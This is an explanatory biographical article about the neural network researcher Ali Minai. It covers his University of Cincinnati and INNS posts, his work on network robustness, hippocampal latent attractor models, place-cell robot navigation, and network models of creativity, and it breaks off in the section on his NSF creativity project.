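# Ali Minai: career, research and public writing

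## Who is Ali Minai, and what positions has he held?

Ali A. Minai is a professor of electrical and computer engineering at the University of Cincinnati and a former president of the International Neural Network Society (INNS). Since the late 1980s he has built mathematical and computer models of neural networks, of the hippocampus (a brain region that people and animals need to form memories of events and find their way), and of groups of interacting people and robots. He also writes essays on artificial intelligence for the online magazine *3 Quarks Daily*, and his papers from 2025 and 2026 discuss what to expect from generally intelligent machines.

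### Neural networks and complex adaptive systems

A neural network is a system of simple connected units, in a brain or a computer, that learns by changing the strengths of its connections. In a brain the units are nerve cells, or neurons. In a typical artificial network each unit receives numbers x₁, x₂, …, xₙ from other units, multiplies each by the strength, or weight, of the connection it came through, and adds up the products. A fixed function f then turns the sum into the unit's own output:

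y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ)

Such a network learns a task from examples, without anyone writing the solution into it. To train one to tell pictures of cats from pictures of dogs, a programmer supplies labelled examples, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly whenever the output is wrong. The best-known algorithm of this kind, backpropagation, works backwards from the error at the output to calculate how much each weight contributed to it. What the network has learned is spread across all the weights, and a single weight usually means little by itself.

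A complex adaptive system is a system of many interacting parts that organises itself and changes in response to its environment. The University of Cincinnati's *Introduction and Mission*, which describes the laboratory Minai directs, includes markets, cities, insect colonies, ecosystems and the immune system among its examples. Self-organisation means that local interactions produce large-scale order without a designer or central controller. A related term, emergence, means that a whole system has properties that none of its parts has.

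Ants show both. An ant that has found food leaves a scent on the ground as it walks home, and other ants tend to follow the stronger scent. When two routes lead to the same food, ants on the shorter one return sooner, so scent builds up on it faster and draws more ants. Before long most of the colony is using the short route, though no ant has compared the two distances or directed the others. The trail has organised itself, and only the colony as a whole has the ability to find the shorter path.

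The two halves of Minai's work, on neural networks and on complex adaptive systems, fit together because a brain is both. He told Soapbox Media, in *UC professor snags $1M INSPIRE grant from National Science Foundation*, that he had started out interested in artificial intelligence "because I have always been fascinated by how brains work". His research later broadened to complex systems in general. Scientists had gradually realised, he said, that the same basic principles underlie all such systems, so the same mathematical and computational methods can be used to study them. The laboratory's description is more cautious. In it, common principles are an assumption on which the study of complex adaptive systems as a single class depends, and the goal of the research is to discover them. The cautious wording is better, because a method that works for both ant colonies and economies does not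 by itself show that the two work alike.

### Education and university posts

Minai took a first degree in electrical engineering in Pakistan. In 1985 he moved to the United States for graduate study at the University of Virginia, where he earned a master's degree in 1987 and a doctorate in 1991, both in electrical engineering. The earliest paper listed in *Ali A Minai*, his entry in the University of Cincinnati's research directory, dates from 1987 and deals with evaluating the layouts of semi-custom computer chips. By 1990 he and R. Williams, a co-author on that paper, were writing about ways to improve backpropagation. His dissertation concerned the robustness of feed-forward neural networks, in which signals travel only from input to output.

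From 1991 to 1993 he stayed at Virginia as a postdoctoral researcher in William B. Levy's laboratory, working on computational models of the hippocampus. He was an electrical engineer, and he gained training in neuroscience there. The hippocampus has remained one of his subjects.

Minai joined the University of Cincinnati in 1993 as a research assistant professor and has worked there since. According to the university, he became an assistant professor in 1994, an associate professor in 2000 and a full professor in 2011. His curriculum vitae on the INNS website (Minai, 2023) says he has also belonged to the university's graduate programme in neuroscience since 2006. Minai's older personal page, *Ali A. Minai*, lists his regular courses as intelligent systems every autumn, complex systems and networks every spring, and linear systems theory and random processes at other times. He was also a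 board member of Ohio Humanities from 2013 to 2019.

Minai directs the Complex Adaptive Systems Laboratory at the University of Cincinnati. In an interview with Soapbox Media, he described projects that included models of brain regions, simulated human communities and the analysis of large bodies of text from news sites and blogs. He said he and his students had to read work from engineering, psychology, neuroscience, sociology and several other fields to carry them out. The interview followed a 2012 grant of about $1 million from the National Science Foundation to study creativity in human networks. According to *Ali A. Minai*, his profile in the university's neuroscience programme, his current research focuses mainly on biologically inspired navigation and spatial mapping, and on the relationship between natural and artificial intelligence. The research directory lists an earlier focus,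 analysing texts to study creative thinking.

Older pages list Minai's department as Electrical Engineering and Computer Science, and newer ones list it as Electrical and Computer Engineering. The University of Cincinnati set up a separate Department of Computer Science on August 15, 2022 and renamed the department that remained, according to the university's *UC positioned for growth in computer science* (2022). Minai stayed in the renamed department and holds a secondary appointment in computer science. His entry in the research directory uses both names, the new one in the summary of his career and the old one in his postal address.

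In November 2026, the University of Cincinnati's *Electrical & Computer Engineering Faculty & Staff* listed Minai as a professor and Vesna Novak as director of the department's graduate programme. The International Neural Network Society's online biography, *Ali Minai*, also calls him director of the programme, but it is out of date on this point.

### The International Neural Network Society

Minai has held senior positions with the International Neural Network Society (INNS), the journal *Neural Networks* and the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN). The society's *Society History* dates its founding to 1987, during a revival of the field. Neural networks had been out of favour for years until the mid-1980s, when researchers took up backpropagation and found that networks with several layers could learn. The neuroscientist and mathematician Stephen Grossberg was the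 society's first president and the journal's founding editor. In *Towards building a neural networks community*, an editorial he wrote on leaving the editorship at the end of 2010, he described the origins of the journal, the society and the conference as closely linked.

The International Neural Network Society's *Bylaws* (2022) state that its purpose is to provide a forum for people who model behaviour and the brain, or who apply neural models to problems in technology. The bylaws also set out what the society's officers do, but they are later than most of Minai's terms, so the rules in his time may have differed in detail.

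He was secretary from 2006 to 2010. The secretary keeps the minutes and signs documents in the society's name. In 2010 he joined the Board of Governors, which directs the society's activities, and in 2012 he became vice-president for conferences. This vice-president asks for proposals for conference locations, helps get bids from venues, nominates candidates to lead each meeting and keeps the board informed of the plans.

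Minai was president in 2015 and 2016, following Ron Sun (2011–12) and Danil Prokhorov (2013–14). The president is the society's chief executive, serves for two years and carries out the board's policies. Under the 2022 rules, ordinary members choose a president-elect, who later becomes president, and the board confirms the president's nominees for secretary and vice-presidents.

The International Neural Network Society's *Presidential Welcome 2023* lists Minai as chair of the awards committee, and he still held that position in January 2026, according to the society's *Leadership*. He was then also one of its elected governors, who serve three-year terms.

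In 2026 Minai, whose membership number is 365, was one of 16 life members of the International Neural Network Society (INNS). INNS created this category in 2025 to honour decades of commitment, and its board appoints life members after reviewing their membership history. Scientific accomplishment counts instead towards becoming a fellow, according to the society's *INNS College of Fellows Members* (2025). Fellows are chosen from former governors, so Minai, a sitting governor, is not yet eligible. He is also a senior member, a rank that requires at least five years in the society and a significant contribution to the theory, applications, teaching or promotion of the subject.

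### His presidency

Minai gave the fullest account of his aims as president in his welcome message in the International Neural Network Society (INNS)'s *International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN) 2015 Program* (2015). The conference took place in Killarney, Ireland, in July 2015. INNS runs the series with the Computational Intelligence Society of IEEE, an engineers' association. Researchers from 66 countries submitted 834 papers, and the organisers accepted 550. The conference chairs said the presentations on big data and deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) were especially strong.

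Minai used the message to announce the first INNS Conference on Big Data, due to open in San Francisco that August. He called it perhaps the society's most ambitious new initiative in many years. He also reported that INNS was planning an initiative to promote diversity within the society and among neural network researchers generally.

The rest of the message is about why the field matters. He placed its researchers "at the intersection of biology and technology" and named five things they were working towards: understanding the neural basis of cognition, explaining mental illness, clarifying how human creativity works, building smart prosthetics and "creating truly intelligent machines". The claims are broad and upbeat, as one would expect from a president welcoming delegates, but the list is informative about his outlook. Intelligent machines come last, as one product of a science of the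 brain, at a time when deep learning was already drawing much of the field towards engineering.

His ceremonial duties included announcing the society's awards for 2015, which went to Michael Hasselmo for work on biological learning, Donald Wunsch for engineering applications and Huanhuan Chen as a young investigator. A photograph in Missouri S&T's *Wunsch earns INNS Gabor Award* (2015) shows him handing Wunsch the prize. The following year he represented INNS in Vancouver, where the IEEE society took its turn as lead organiser.

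### Conferences, journals and books

In 2011 Minai was general chair of two international conferences. The International Conference on Complex Systems ran in Boston from June 26 to July 1, and the International Joint Conference on Neural Networks (IJCNN) ran in San Jose, California, from July 31 to August 5. He obtained a $19,990 National Science Foundation grant for a special programme at the San Jose meeting called "From Brains to Machines". He was also workshops chair of IJCNN in 2007 and 2020, and tutorials chair in 2009. For the complex systems series, he sat on the executive committee from 2000 to 2011 and helped to organise six conferences. He chaired the series again in 2018 and co-chaired it in 2020.

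Minai has been an action editor of *Neural Networks* since 2009, handling the review of individual submissions. Before that he was an associate editor of *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks*, and he returned to the journal after IEEE renamed it *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks and Learning Systems*. He also served on the editorial boards of *Cognitive Systems Research* and *Complexity*, and edited a Springer book series on complex systems with the New England Complex Systems Institute.

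Minai has co-edited books on a wider range of subjects than his own laboratory's work covers. They include *Complex Engineered Systems* (2006), *Conflict and Complexity* (2015), which is about terrorism, insurgency and ethnic violence, and *Creativity and Innovation* (2021). INNS gives the total as ten, while his curriculum vitae gives it as twelve. The second total includes books on cognitive models as well as complex systems, which may explain the difference.

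The sources agree on when he was secretary and president of INNS. On several other posts they do not:

| Post | International Neural Network Society | Minai, 2023 CV | University of Cincinnati | Minai, older page |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INNS vice-president for conferences | 2012–14 | 2012–14 | 2013–14 | 2013–14 |
| INNS Board of Governors | 2010–14, 2021–25 | 2010–19, from 2020 | 2010–19, from 2021 | from 2010 |
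| *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks* | 2001–08 | 2001–08 | 2001–08 | 2000–08 |
| The same journal under its new title | 2016–21 | 2016–20 | 2016–21 | from 2016 |
| Springer series on complex systems | no dates | 2011–20 | 2011–18 | from 2012 |

Most of these gaps are only a year or two and change nothing of substance. The International Neural Network Society's own dates are the safest for the offices he held there, except that 2025 is wrong as the end of his second period on the board. The society announced his election as a governor for 2024–2026, and he was still on the board in January 2026. Its biography may end his first period in 2014 because he then became president, and the president has a separate seat on the board, but this leaves 2017 to 2019 unexplained.

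## What did he contribute to neural networks and models of the hippocampus?

Minai first studied how well a trained neural network keeps working when parts of it fail. After his doctorate he turned to the hippocampus and proposed an explanation of how the same cells can represent different surroundings. More recently, he has used models of hippocampal cells to guide simulated robots.

### The robustness of feed-forward networks

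In *Perturbation Response in Feedforward Networks*, Minai and Williams (1994) complained that the field had accepted the robustness of neural networks "mostly on faith". A network is robust if its output changes only slightly when something disturbs its units or weights. Around 1990, researchers claimed robustness as one of the main advantages of neural networks, but few had checked it. Because learning was spread across so many weights, it seemed that no single fault should matter much. Engineers who hoped to build networks into chips had good reason to want this to be true, since chip components are imprecise and sometimes fail.

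Minai was already working on the problem as a student. In an undated Usenet post from the University of Virginia, he pointed readers to a March 1990 paper on errors in a network's weights and explained that he was studying disturbances in neurons' outputs instead. He wrote that he had searched the literature fairly thoroughly and would welcome any references he had missed.

The year after he finished his dissertation, Minai and Williams (1992), in *Perturbation response in feed-forward neural networks*, asked how sensitive a trained network is to disturbances in individual internal neurons. They used a first-order approximation, which treats the effect of a small disturbance as proportional to its size. If the output yᵢ of internal unit i shifts by δᵢ, the network's output z shifts by about

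Δz ≈ Σᵢ (∂z/∂yᵢ) δᵢ

The derivative ∂z/∂yᵢ measures how strongly the final output depends on that unit. Suppose it is 0.5 for one unit, and the disturbance is equally likely to take any value between −0.1 and 0.1. The disturbance then has a standard deviation of about 0.058, and the resulting output error has a standard deviation of about 0.029. An engineer can calculate this without running the network thousands of times with random faults.

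Minai and Williams derived a model that predicts such statistics from basic information about the disturbances. They tested it on several trained networks and on random ones, but only for simple uniform disturbances and non-output units. In the 1994 paper they gave three uses for these predictions. An engineer can estimate how much internal error a network will tolerate, or choose between networks that model the same data. The third use, which attracted them most, was theoretical. The method relates the performance of a whole network to that of its components, so it might become the basis of a theory of distributed representation.

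The approximation is reliable only when disturbances are small. Alippi (2004), in *A Training-time Analysis of Robustness in Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, dropped that restriction and estimated robustness by random sampling. He found that it depends on the type of network, the application, the training algorithm and even the starting point of training. Complex networks were not necessarily more robust than simpler ones, which supports Minai and Williams's decision not to take robustness for granted.

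### From random networks to place cells

In Levy's laboratory, Minai worked on recurrent networks, whose connections form loops, so a cell's output can return to it through other cells. The University of Cincinnati's list of his publications includes "The dynamics of sparse random networks", which he and Levy published in 1993. In a sparse random network, each cell connects to a small, randomly chosen fraction of the others. Modellers often use such networks as a simplified picture of CA3, a part of the hippocampus whose cells have many connections with one another. Without outside input, such a network can settle into one pattern of activity, repeat a short cycle, or run for a very long time without repeating. Researchers need to understand this behaviour before they can use the network as a model of memory.

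Minai's best-known subject in the hippocampus is the place cell, a neuron that fires mainly when an animal is in a particular area, called the cell's place field. John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported the first place cells in rats in 1971. Different cells have different fields, which together cover a whole room, so the pattern of activity across many cells indicates where the animal is. In 2001 Minai, Phillip Best and Aaron White reviewed research on place cells in the *Annual Review of Neuroscience*. Minai listed the review among his selected publications in the curriculum vitae on the International Neural Network Society's website, and his laboratory's papers from 2025 and 2026 still cite it.

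A cell's place field can change when a rat moves to another room, which neuroscientists call remapping. A cell that fired near the door of the first room may fire in the middle of the second, or not at all. In *A latent attractors model of context selection in the dentate gyrus-hilus system*, Doboli and colleagues (1999) drew attention to the paradox that settings with very similar sensory cues can produce quite distinct maps. If the animal's senses alone determined which cells fire, those maps should be similar, so the hippocampus must also have information about context, meaning the wider situation the animal is in or what it is doing there.

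### Ordinary and latent attractors

The explanation Minai and his colleagues proposed is a variation on an older idea. An attractor is a pattern of activity that a network settles into from many starting points. Networks with attractors can work as associative memories, which recall a whole pattern from a part of it. If a network has stored a face as an attractor and receives only the eyes and nose as input, its connections fill in the rest.

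In 2001 Minai and Jason Bohland published a paper on building an efficient associative memory with a small-world architecture. A small-world network has mostly short connections between neighbours, plus a few long ones that act as shortcuts. It needs much less wiring than a network with random connections across its whole width, which matters in both brains and chips, and activity can still get from one side to the other in a few steps.

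An ordinary attractor network would make a poor place-cell map of a room. It would settle into the stored pattern for that room and stay there, so its activity would indicate which room the animal was in but not where in the room. Simona Doboli and Minai addressed this problem with latent attractors. They explained in *Network capacity analysis for latent attractor computation* (2003) that a latent attractor channels the network's response to outside input but never appears as a complete pattern itself.

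### How the latent attractor model works

Doboli, Minai and Best gave the full account in *Latent Attractors* (2000). They placed the mechanism in the dentate gyrus, through which much of the input to the hippocampus passes, and in the hilus, the area next to it. Granule cells in the dentate gyrus receive signals from the cortex and excite cells in the hilus, which send signals back to the granule cells. This loop has two connections, or synapses, whereas a network of cells that excite one another directly has one.

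The model's cells belong to groups, one for each context. *A comparison of context-dependent hippocampal place codes* (Doboli, Minai and Best, 2000) describes the groups as internally cooperative and mutually competitive. Cells in a group support one another through the loop and suppress the cells of other groups. The groups can form by Hebbian learning, which strengthens connections between cells that are active together.

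Once a group dominates, the loop makes all its cells more ready to fire, but they still need sensory input to do so. That input differs from place to place, so only the cells in the group that respond to the animal's current position become active. As the animal moves, different cells in the group become active and keep the rest ready to fire, so the context stays the same while the active cells change. Signals from these cells then pass to CA3 and other parts of the hippocampus, where they select different place cells in different contexts.

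As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are two groups of three cells, A and B, and inhibition lets only the cell with the highest total fire. Each cell's total is its sensory input, plus 4 if a cell in its group fired a moment ago. The animal visits two places, first with group A favoured and then with group B favoured.

| | A1 | A2 | A3 | B1 | B2 | B3 | Cell that fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
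| Place 1, sensory input only | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 3 | |
| Place 1, group A favoured | 9 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 6 | 3 | A1 |
| Place 1, group B favoured | 5 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 7 | B2 |
| Place 2, sensory input only | 1 | 3 | 6 | 7 | 2 | 2 | |
| Place 2, group A favoured | 5 | 7 | 10 | 7 | 2 | 2 | A3 |
| Place 2, group B favoured | 1 | 3 | 6 | 11 | 6 | 6 | B1 |

The sensory input at each place is the same in both contexts, but A1 and then A3 fire in one, while B2 and then B1 fire in the other. On sensory input alone, B2 and B1 would fire in both contexts. If B2's input at place 1 rose from 6 to 10, however, it would exceed A1's total of 9, and the support would pass to group B. A network like this can therefore keep the same map after small changes in its surroundings and switch maps after a large one. If the support were so strong that all three members of a group fired wherever the animal went,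 the group would be an ordinary attractor, and its activity would no longer show where the animal was.

In simulations, the 1999 version of the model produced different maps for similar environments and a consistent map within each one. In the longer paper, Doboli and colleagues reported that a network with very little built-in structure could do this robustly, and that its place codes had realistic attributes. The simulations show that a two-synapse loop could maintain a context, but whether the loop in a real hippocampus does so remains open.

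### Experiments and rival models

Some evidence supports the proposal's claim about where context enters the hippocampus. Earlier experiments had given conflicting results on whether granule cells remap at all. *Global remapping in granule cells and mossy cells* reports recordings from mice foraging in different environments. Both granule cells and mossy cells, the main excitatory cells of the hilus, remapped robustly, though by different mechanisms. Most of the granule cells with place fields contributed to separate maps for separate contexts. This is what one would expect if the dentate gyrus sorted contexts, but it does not show whether the return signals from the hilus are responsible. A more direct test would silence the mossy cells and check whether an animal's granule cells still represent two similar rooms differently.

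Other models also put the selection in the dentate gyrus but explain it differently. *Place Cells, Grid Cells, Attractors, and Remapping* describes the contextual gating model, first presented in 2008. In this model, information about both context and position arrives from outside, so no loop has to store the context. The two kinds of signal meet in the branches of a granule cell, where the contextual signals determine which spatial signals get through. Hsu's proposal in *The dentate gyrus as a filter or gate* (2007) is closer to that of Doboli and colleagues. He proposed that mossy cells help granule cells recognise incoming patterns through a combination of association and competition.

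A third possibility is that this happens in CA3, whose cells excite one another directly. Doboli and colleagues considered this possibility in 2000 when they compared one-layer and two-layer networks. Researchers have since tested for attractors in CA3 by gradually changing one familiar setting into another. If each setting had its own attractor, activity should have jumped from one pattern to the other. Solstad, Yousif and Sejnowski (2014) write in *Place Cell Rate Remapping by CA3 Recurrent Collaterals* that average activity changed gradually instead, although individual cells varied. They built a CA3 model to examine whether attractors could still be responsible.

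Those results suggest that competition between separate groups is at most part of how the hippocampus represents context. They do not refute the latent attractor model, because they concern rate remapping, in which cells keep their place fields and change only how strongly they fire, whereas Doboli and colleagues wanted to explain why different cells become active. In 2022 Minai, Adedapo Alabi and Dieter Vanderelst published a model with another mechanism, in which context-dependent maps come from computation in the branches of place cells. Minai and Doboli had meanwhile extended latent attractors to other tasks, such as telling the order of events, and Minai later used related ideas in his models of how people generate ideas.

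### Learning a route from one success

With Alabi and Vanderelst, Minai also moved from explaining place cells to using them. Most artificial systems need a great deal of practice to learn from rewards and penalties (reinforcement learning), whereas a rat can remember the way to food after finding it once. In *Rapid Learning of Spatial Representations for Goal-Directed Navigation*, Alabi, Vanderelst and Minai (2022) tried to reproduce this ability in a simulated robot. The journal *Neural Networks* published the work in 2023.

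The robot's place cells get their input from boundary vector cells, a type of neuron that fires when there is a wall or obstacle at a certain distance in a certain compass direction. Each place cell starts with connections from a random selection of these. Its internal state sᵢ changes according to

τ dsᵢ/dt = −sᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼbⱼ − G₁ Σⱼ bⱼ − G₂ Σₖ pₖ

Here τ sets the speed of change, bⱼ is the firing rate of boundary cell j, Wᵢⱼ is the weight of its connection to place cell i, and pₖ is the firing rate of place cell k. The first sum excites the cell. The other two inhibit it, by amounts that the constants G₁ and G₂ set, so that only the best-matched cells fire. A second equation governs learning:

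τ_w dWᵢⱼ/dt = pᵢ(bⱼ − pᵢWᵢⱼ/α)

The connection between two cells grows stronger when both are active, and the term with the constant α stops it from growing without limit. As the robot explores, the place fields organise themselves so that each place cell responds to one region. The robot also learns which fields lie next to each other in each of eight directions.

When the robot first finds its goal, the model runs a replay. Activity spreads backwards from the place cells at the goal to those for neighbouring locations, and then further out. Each cell's connection to a reward cell grows stronger, by less with each step away from the goal. The result is a map of how promising each location is. To choose a move, the model calculates which place cells would be active after one step in each of the eight directions, and how strongly they would drive the reward cell. Researchers have observed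 counterparts of both processes in rats, which replay recent routes after a reward and pause at junctions while the place cells for locations along the possible paths become active in sequence.

Alabi and colleagues tested the robot on a version of the Morris water maze, in which a rat has to find a platform it cannot see. The robot could detect the goal only on reaching it. They ran 20 trials of four runs each in an open square arena, starting every run from a different random location, and measured each path's excess length as a fraction of the shortest possible path. Paths became more direct over the four runs, mostly between the first and the second. The further the robot wandered on the first run, the smaller the excess tended to be on the second (correlation −0.53), because a longer search mapped more of the arena.

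In the 2022 version of the paper, Alabi and colleagues compare the robot's later runs only with its first run, not with other algorithms. The comparison shows that the robot learned quickly, but not that the method is faster than others. Because the model had few place cells, they first let the robot explore without a goal until its place fields were tidy. The robot therefore already had a partly prepared map when it learned the way to the goal from a single success.

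The robot coped well with two of three mazes that contained obstacles. In the third it often wandered. Its first search had covered only a small part of the maze, and the obstacles divided the space into four compartments that gave similar rangefinder readings. Some place cells fired in several compartments, so the robot would set off in a direction that was right for a different one. Researchers call this confusion aliasing. As in the problem from 2000, places that need different codes produce similar input, but here those places are within a single maze.

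### Telling similar places apart

Alabi and colleagues suggested three remedies: richer senses, place fields of several sizes, and grid cells. Minai and his students have since tried all three.

In *Improved Accuracy of Robot Localization Using 3-D LiDAR …* (2025), Gerstenslager, Dukenbaev and Minai made the boundary cells sensitive to vertical angle, using a laser scanner that measures distances above the robot as well as around it. They divided a 10-metre arena with two crossed walls and tilted the walls by 0, 30, 45 or 60 degrees. In the two-dimensional model, about 30 to 40 per cent of place cells had more than one field at every tilt. In the three-dimensional models, this fell to about 5 per cent at 60 degrees. Vertical sensing made little difference when the walls were upright, because the four compartments looked alike at every height.

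In *A Reinforcement Learning-Based Model for Mapping and Goal-Directed Navigation*, Dukenbaev, Gerstenslager and colleagues (2026) gave the robot small, medium and large place fields in parallel. Small fields are precise but give little guidance far from the goal, while large ones give a general direction but blur narrow gaps. At each step, the model gives more weight to whichever size distinguishes most clearly between the possible directions. The table shows the average number of steps to the goal over 20 trials in three of the four arenas, after the robot had learned its map.

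| Arena | Small fields | Medium fields | Large fields | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1,605 | 480 | 547 | 532 |
| Two obstacles | 839 | 1,523 | 1,816 | 848 |
| Goal behind a wall | 995 | 2,616 | 3,752 | 780 |

The combination was slightly behind medium fields in the open arena and small fields among two obstacles, although Dukenbaev and colleagues concluded that it matched or beat the best single size everywhere. Its advantage was that it never did badly, while each single size did badly in at least one environment. It also learned best. When robots started in the open arena with no map, the combination averaged about 738 steps after the first few episodes, against 1,438 for large fields, 1,788 for medium and 4,301 for small. The combined model had the most place cells, but cell count alone cannot explain the result, since the small-field model had the most cells of the three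 single-size versions and learned worst.

The largest improvement came from grid cells, neurons that fire at many points across an environment in a regular triangular pattern. In *The Role of Grid Cells in Reducing Spatial Aliasing*, Johnson, Ghizawi and Minai (2026) added 400 grid cells to a model with 400 boundary cells and 1,000 place cells. They scored aliasing by how similar the place-cell activity was at distant locations, and averaged the score over five trials in each of three 20-metre environments. The average score fell by 95 per cent in an open arena, 97 per cent in a maze and 99 per cent in an arena with a cross-shaped obstacle, where the four quarters had been hardest to tell apart.

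A real robot probably could not match these figures. Johnson and colleagues calculated each grid cell's activity directly from the robot's position in the simulator, so the place cells received accurate information about location. An animal has to estimate its position partly by keeping track of its own movements, and its errors build up. Johnson and colleagues plan to replace the calculated grid cells with an attractor network, which would let them test how much of the improvement remains.

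## How did he study creativity and other complex systems?

Minai applied ideas from his neural models to much larger systems, including groups of people, online communities and swarms, because he believes the same basic principles underlie them all. According to the International Neural Network Society's biography of him, his research stems from "a unified view of complex adaptive systems" and applies the principles of self-organisation, complex networks and nonlinear dynamics (the study of systems whose responses are not proportional to their causes). His work on creativity is a good test of this view because it starts with one person's thoughts and extends to groups.

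### Ideas as temporary patterns

Psychologists widely accept that new ideas come from combining existing concepts. Someone who thinks of a mobile library, for example, has combined a library with a bus. Minai and his colleagues wanted to explain how a network of neurons could produce such combinations without a separate part that decides what to combine.

In 2009 Laxmi Iyer, Simona Doboli, Minai and three co-authors published a paper in *Neural Networks* on idea generation and priming, and members of the group presented three related papers at a conference in Atlanta. *A dynamical connectionist model of idea generation* (Minai, Iyer and colleagues, 2009) describes the main parts of the group's model, which has levels for features, concepts, categories and earlier ideas. "Has wheels" would be a feature, "bus" a concept and "transport" a category. Information about the task and its goals influences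 which of these become active. Several concepts active together form a possible idea. An internal critic evaluates it, and its feedback affects where the activity goes next.

Activity in this model is itinerant. It keeps moving from one temporary pattern to another, whereas an ordinary attractor network would settle on one combination and stay there. Some combinations dissolve almost at once, but others last for a while, and in a later version of the model a person consciously recognises these as ideas.

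Minai and colleagues also matched the model's parts to the brain. They placed meanings in the temporal, frontal and parietal cortices and working memory in the prefrontal cortex. In their account, the basal ganglia select what gets attention and the dopamine system supplies the reward signal. They described the model as abstract. Its simulations show that parts like these can search for new and meaningful combinations, but do not test whether each brain region does the job assigned to it.

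### How priming changes the search

Priming means exposing people to a word or idea that makes related concepts come to mind more easily. In a network model, a prime is extra input to some of the concepts. A simplified equation, which leaves out the levels and the critic, shows the effect. The total input to concept i is

hᵢ = Σⱼ wᵢⱼxⱼ + cᵢ + pᵢ − fᵢ

Here xⱼ is the activity of concept j, wᵢⱼ is the strength of its association with concept i, cᵢ is the support from the task, pᵢ is the prime, and fᵢ is fatigue, which builds up while concept i is active and lets other concepts become active instead.

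Suppose a student is thinking of ways to improve a university. This simplified example leaves out the associations and lets only the subject with the highest total become active. The task gives parking 6 and libraries 3, and each idea about parking adds 2 to its fatigue. After two ideas, parking has fallen to 2, so the student moves on to libraries. A prime worth 4 would raise libraries to 7, so the student would start there. The same prime applied to parking would raise it to 10, and the student would have four ideas about parking before moving on to libraries. Priming a subject that already comes easily can therefore crowd out a less accessible one.

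In *A conceptual neural model of idea generation*, Doboli, Brown and Minai (2009) extended a 1998 model of associative memory by Vincent Brown and others. They represented each category as a network of concepts and each idea as a combination of concepts. They compared their simulations with experiments on priming categories of low and high accessibility, psychologists' term for how easily a category comes to mind.

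Iyer, Minai and colleagues (2009), in *Effects of relevant and irrelevant primes on idea generation*, found that even primes unrelated to the task could modestly increase the number of ideas if the context was familiar or resembled a familiar one, but brought no benefit in an unfamiliar context. A plausible reason is that an irrelevant prime moves activity out of a pattern it is stuck in, and only a well-learned context can guide it back to something useful.

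Data from an earlier experiment had prompted these simulations, and the comparison was qualitative. Matching results the modellers already had is weaker evidence than a successful prediction. But the contrast between familiar and unfamiliar contexts is easy to test. An experimenter could give the same irrelevant words to people working on familiar and unfamiliar problems and see whether only one group has more ideas.

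The timing of outside suggestions matters too. In *Modeling the effect of hint timing on the idea generation process* (2013), Doboli, Jacques and colleagues reported new experiments in which hints sometimes helped and sometimes hindered people as they received them, but people who had received hints consistently produced more ideas afterwards. They studied the effect with two models: a neural network in which ideas emerge from the activity of concepts, and a simpler model of chance associations.

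### Why the layout of associations matters

If thoughts move along associations, the layout of those associations should affect which ideas a person has. In the 1960s, the psychologist Sarnoff Mednick similarly proposed that less creative people have a few very strong associations with each concept, such as "chair" with "table", while more creative people have associations that are more even in strength and so reach remote concepts more easily. In *Thinking in prose and poetry* (2013), Doumit, Marupaka and Minai called this theory influential and linked it to their own network model.

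Minai, Nagendra Marupaka and Iyer had used that model in 2012 to compare layouts. They were interested in two properties that researchers had found in the semantic networks of many languages. One was the small-world structure that Minai had already used in his associative memory of 2001. The other was a scale-free structure, in which most words have few associations but a small number of hubs have very many. In a scale-free network the share of words with k associations falls roughly as

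P(k) ∝ k^(−γ)

If γ is 3, for example, words with 20 associations are one-eighth as common as words with 10.

Marupaka, Iyer and Minai varied these properties and used several measures of how effective the simulated thinking was. Networks that were both small-world and scale-free were significantly better at generating unique combinations of concepts. This makes intuitive sense because dense local connections keep related concepts together, while shortcuts and hubs let activity reach distant ones in a few steps.

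Later research on people partly supports the link. Those who do well on Mednick's Remote Associates Test, in which people look for a word that connects three others, tend to have small-world semantic networks. Kenett, Hills and colleagues studied how people search their memory, distinguishing between staying with one meaning of an ambiguous word and switching between its meanings. Switching was related to a better ability to combine remote associates, to the structure of people's semantic memory, and to the executive abilities they use to control their attention and actions. The structure of semantic memory is therefore unlikely to be the whole explanation. Since the semantic networks of many languages are small-world and scale-free, those properties may better explain why human thinking in general is productive than why one person is more creative than another.

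### The Hunting of the Spark

Minai and colleagues had already begun to extend their work from individuals to groups in the Atlanta papers. They briefly described a simulation of many interacting thinkers, which they meant to use to study the benefits of cognitive diversity. A group might mix convergent thinkers, who narrow the options, with divergent thinkers, who add to them. In 2010 Minai, A. G. Ghanem and J. G. Uber published a similar model of how ideas and communities shape each other, according to the University of Cincinnati.

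In 2012 the National Science Foundation (NSF) awarded him $999,762 to study groups on a larger scale, in a project called "The Hunting of the Spark: A Systematic Study of Natural Creativity in Human Networks". He had held two earlier NSF grants for research on creativity, worth $194,647 and $164,453. The new project was one of 40 in the first round of INSPIRE, a programme for research that did not fit within a single scientific field. LSU's *NSF announces new INSPIRE awards* also lists an award to Harry Dankowicz, who, like Minai, was looking for common ground between very different systems. His project was on self-organisation in human and insect networks.

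The project's main question was how connections between people increase or suppress innovation. According to its proposal, reproduced in the grants database Grantome, the internet lets large numbers of distant people work together at almost no cost, but nobody understood collective innovation well enough to use this well. Sparks (2012) wrote in *Education Week* that the project might help teachers, who often see pupils have a creative spark but cannot identify how it happens.

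Minai was principal investigator, and Soapbox Media listed his four partners at three other universities. Each had a different part in the work:

| Institution | Researchers | Main task |
|---|---|---|
| University of Cincinnati (lead) | Ali Minai | Computer models of data from laboratory groups and online sources |
| Hofstra University | Simona Doboli | The same models, with expertise in brainstorming |
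| Stony Brook University | Alex Doboli | A framework for field studies and data mining |
| University of Texas at Arlington | Paul Paulus, Jared Kenworthy | Laboratory experiments to test the models |

The team planned to look for patterns of innovation among researchers and engineers, then check them in controlled experiments. This was sensible because field data alone could not show that a pattern of connections had caused a group to innovate. Inventive people may simply choose to work together. Experiments can assign people to groups, but only briefly and on a small scale.

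One plan drew directly on the unified view. As NSF's *Hunting the spark of creativity* explains, the team was looking for modules in neural networks, social networks and networks of knowledge. A module is a part of a network with strong links inside it and weak links to the rest. A standard measure of how well a network divides into modules is

Q = Σ_c [L_c/m − (d_c/2m)²]

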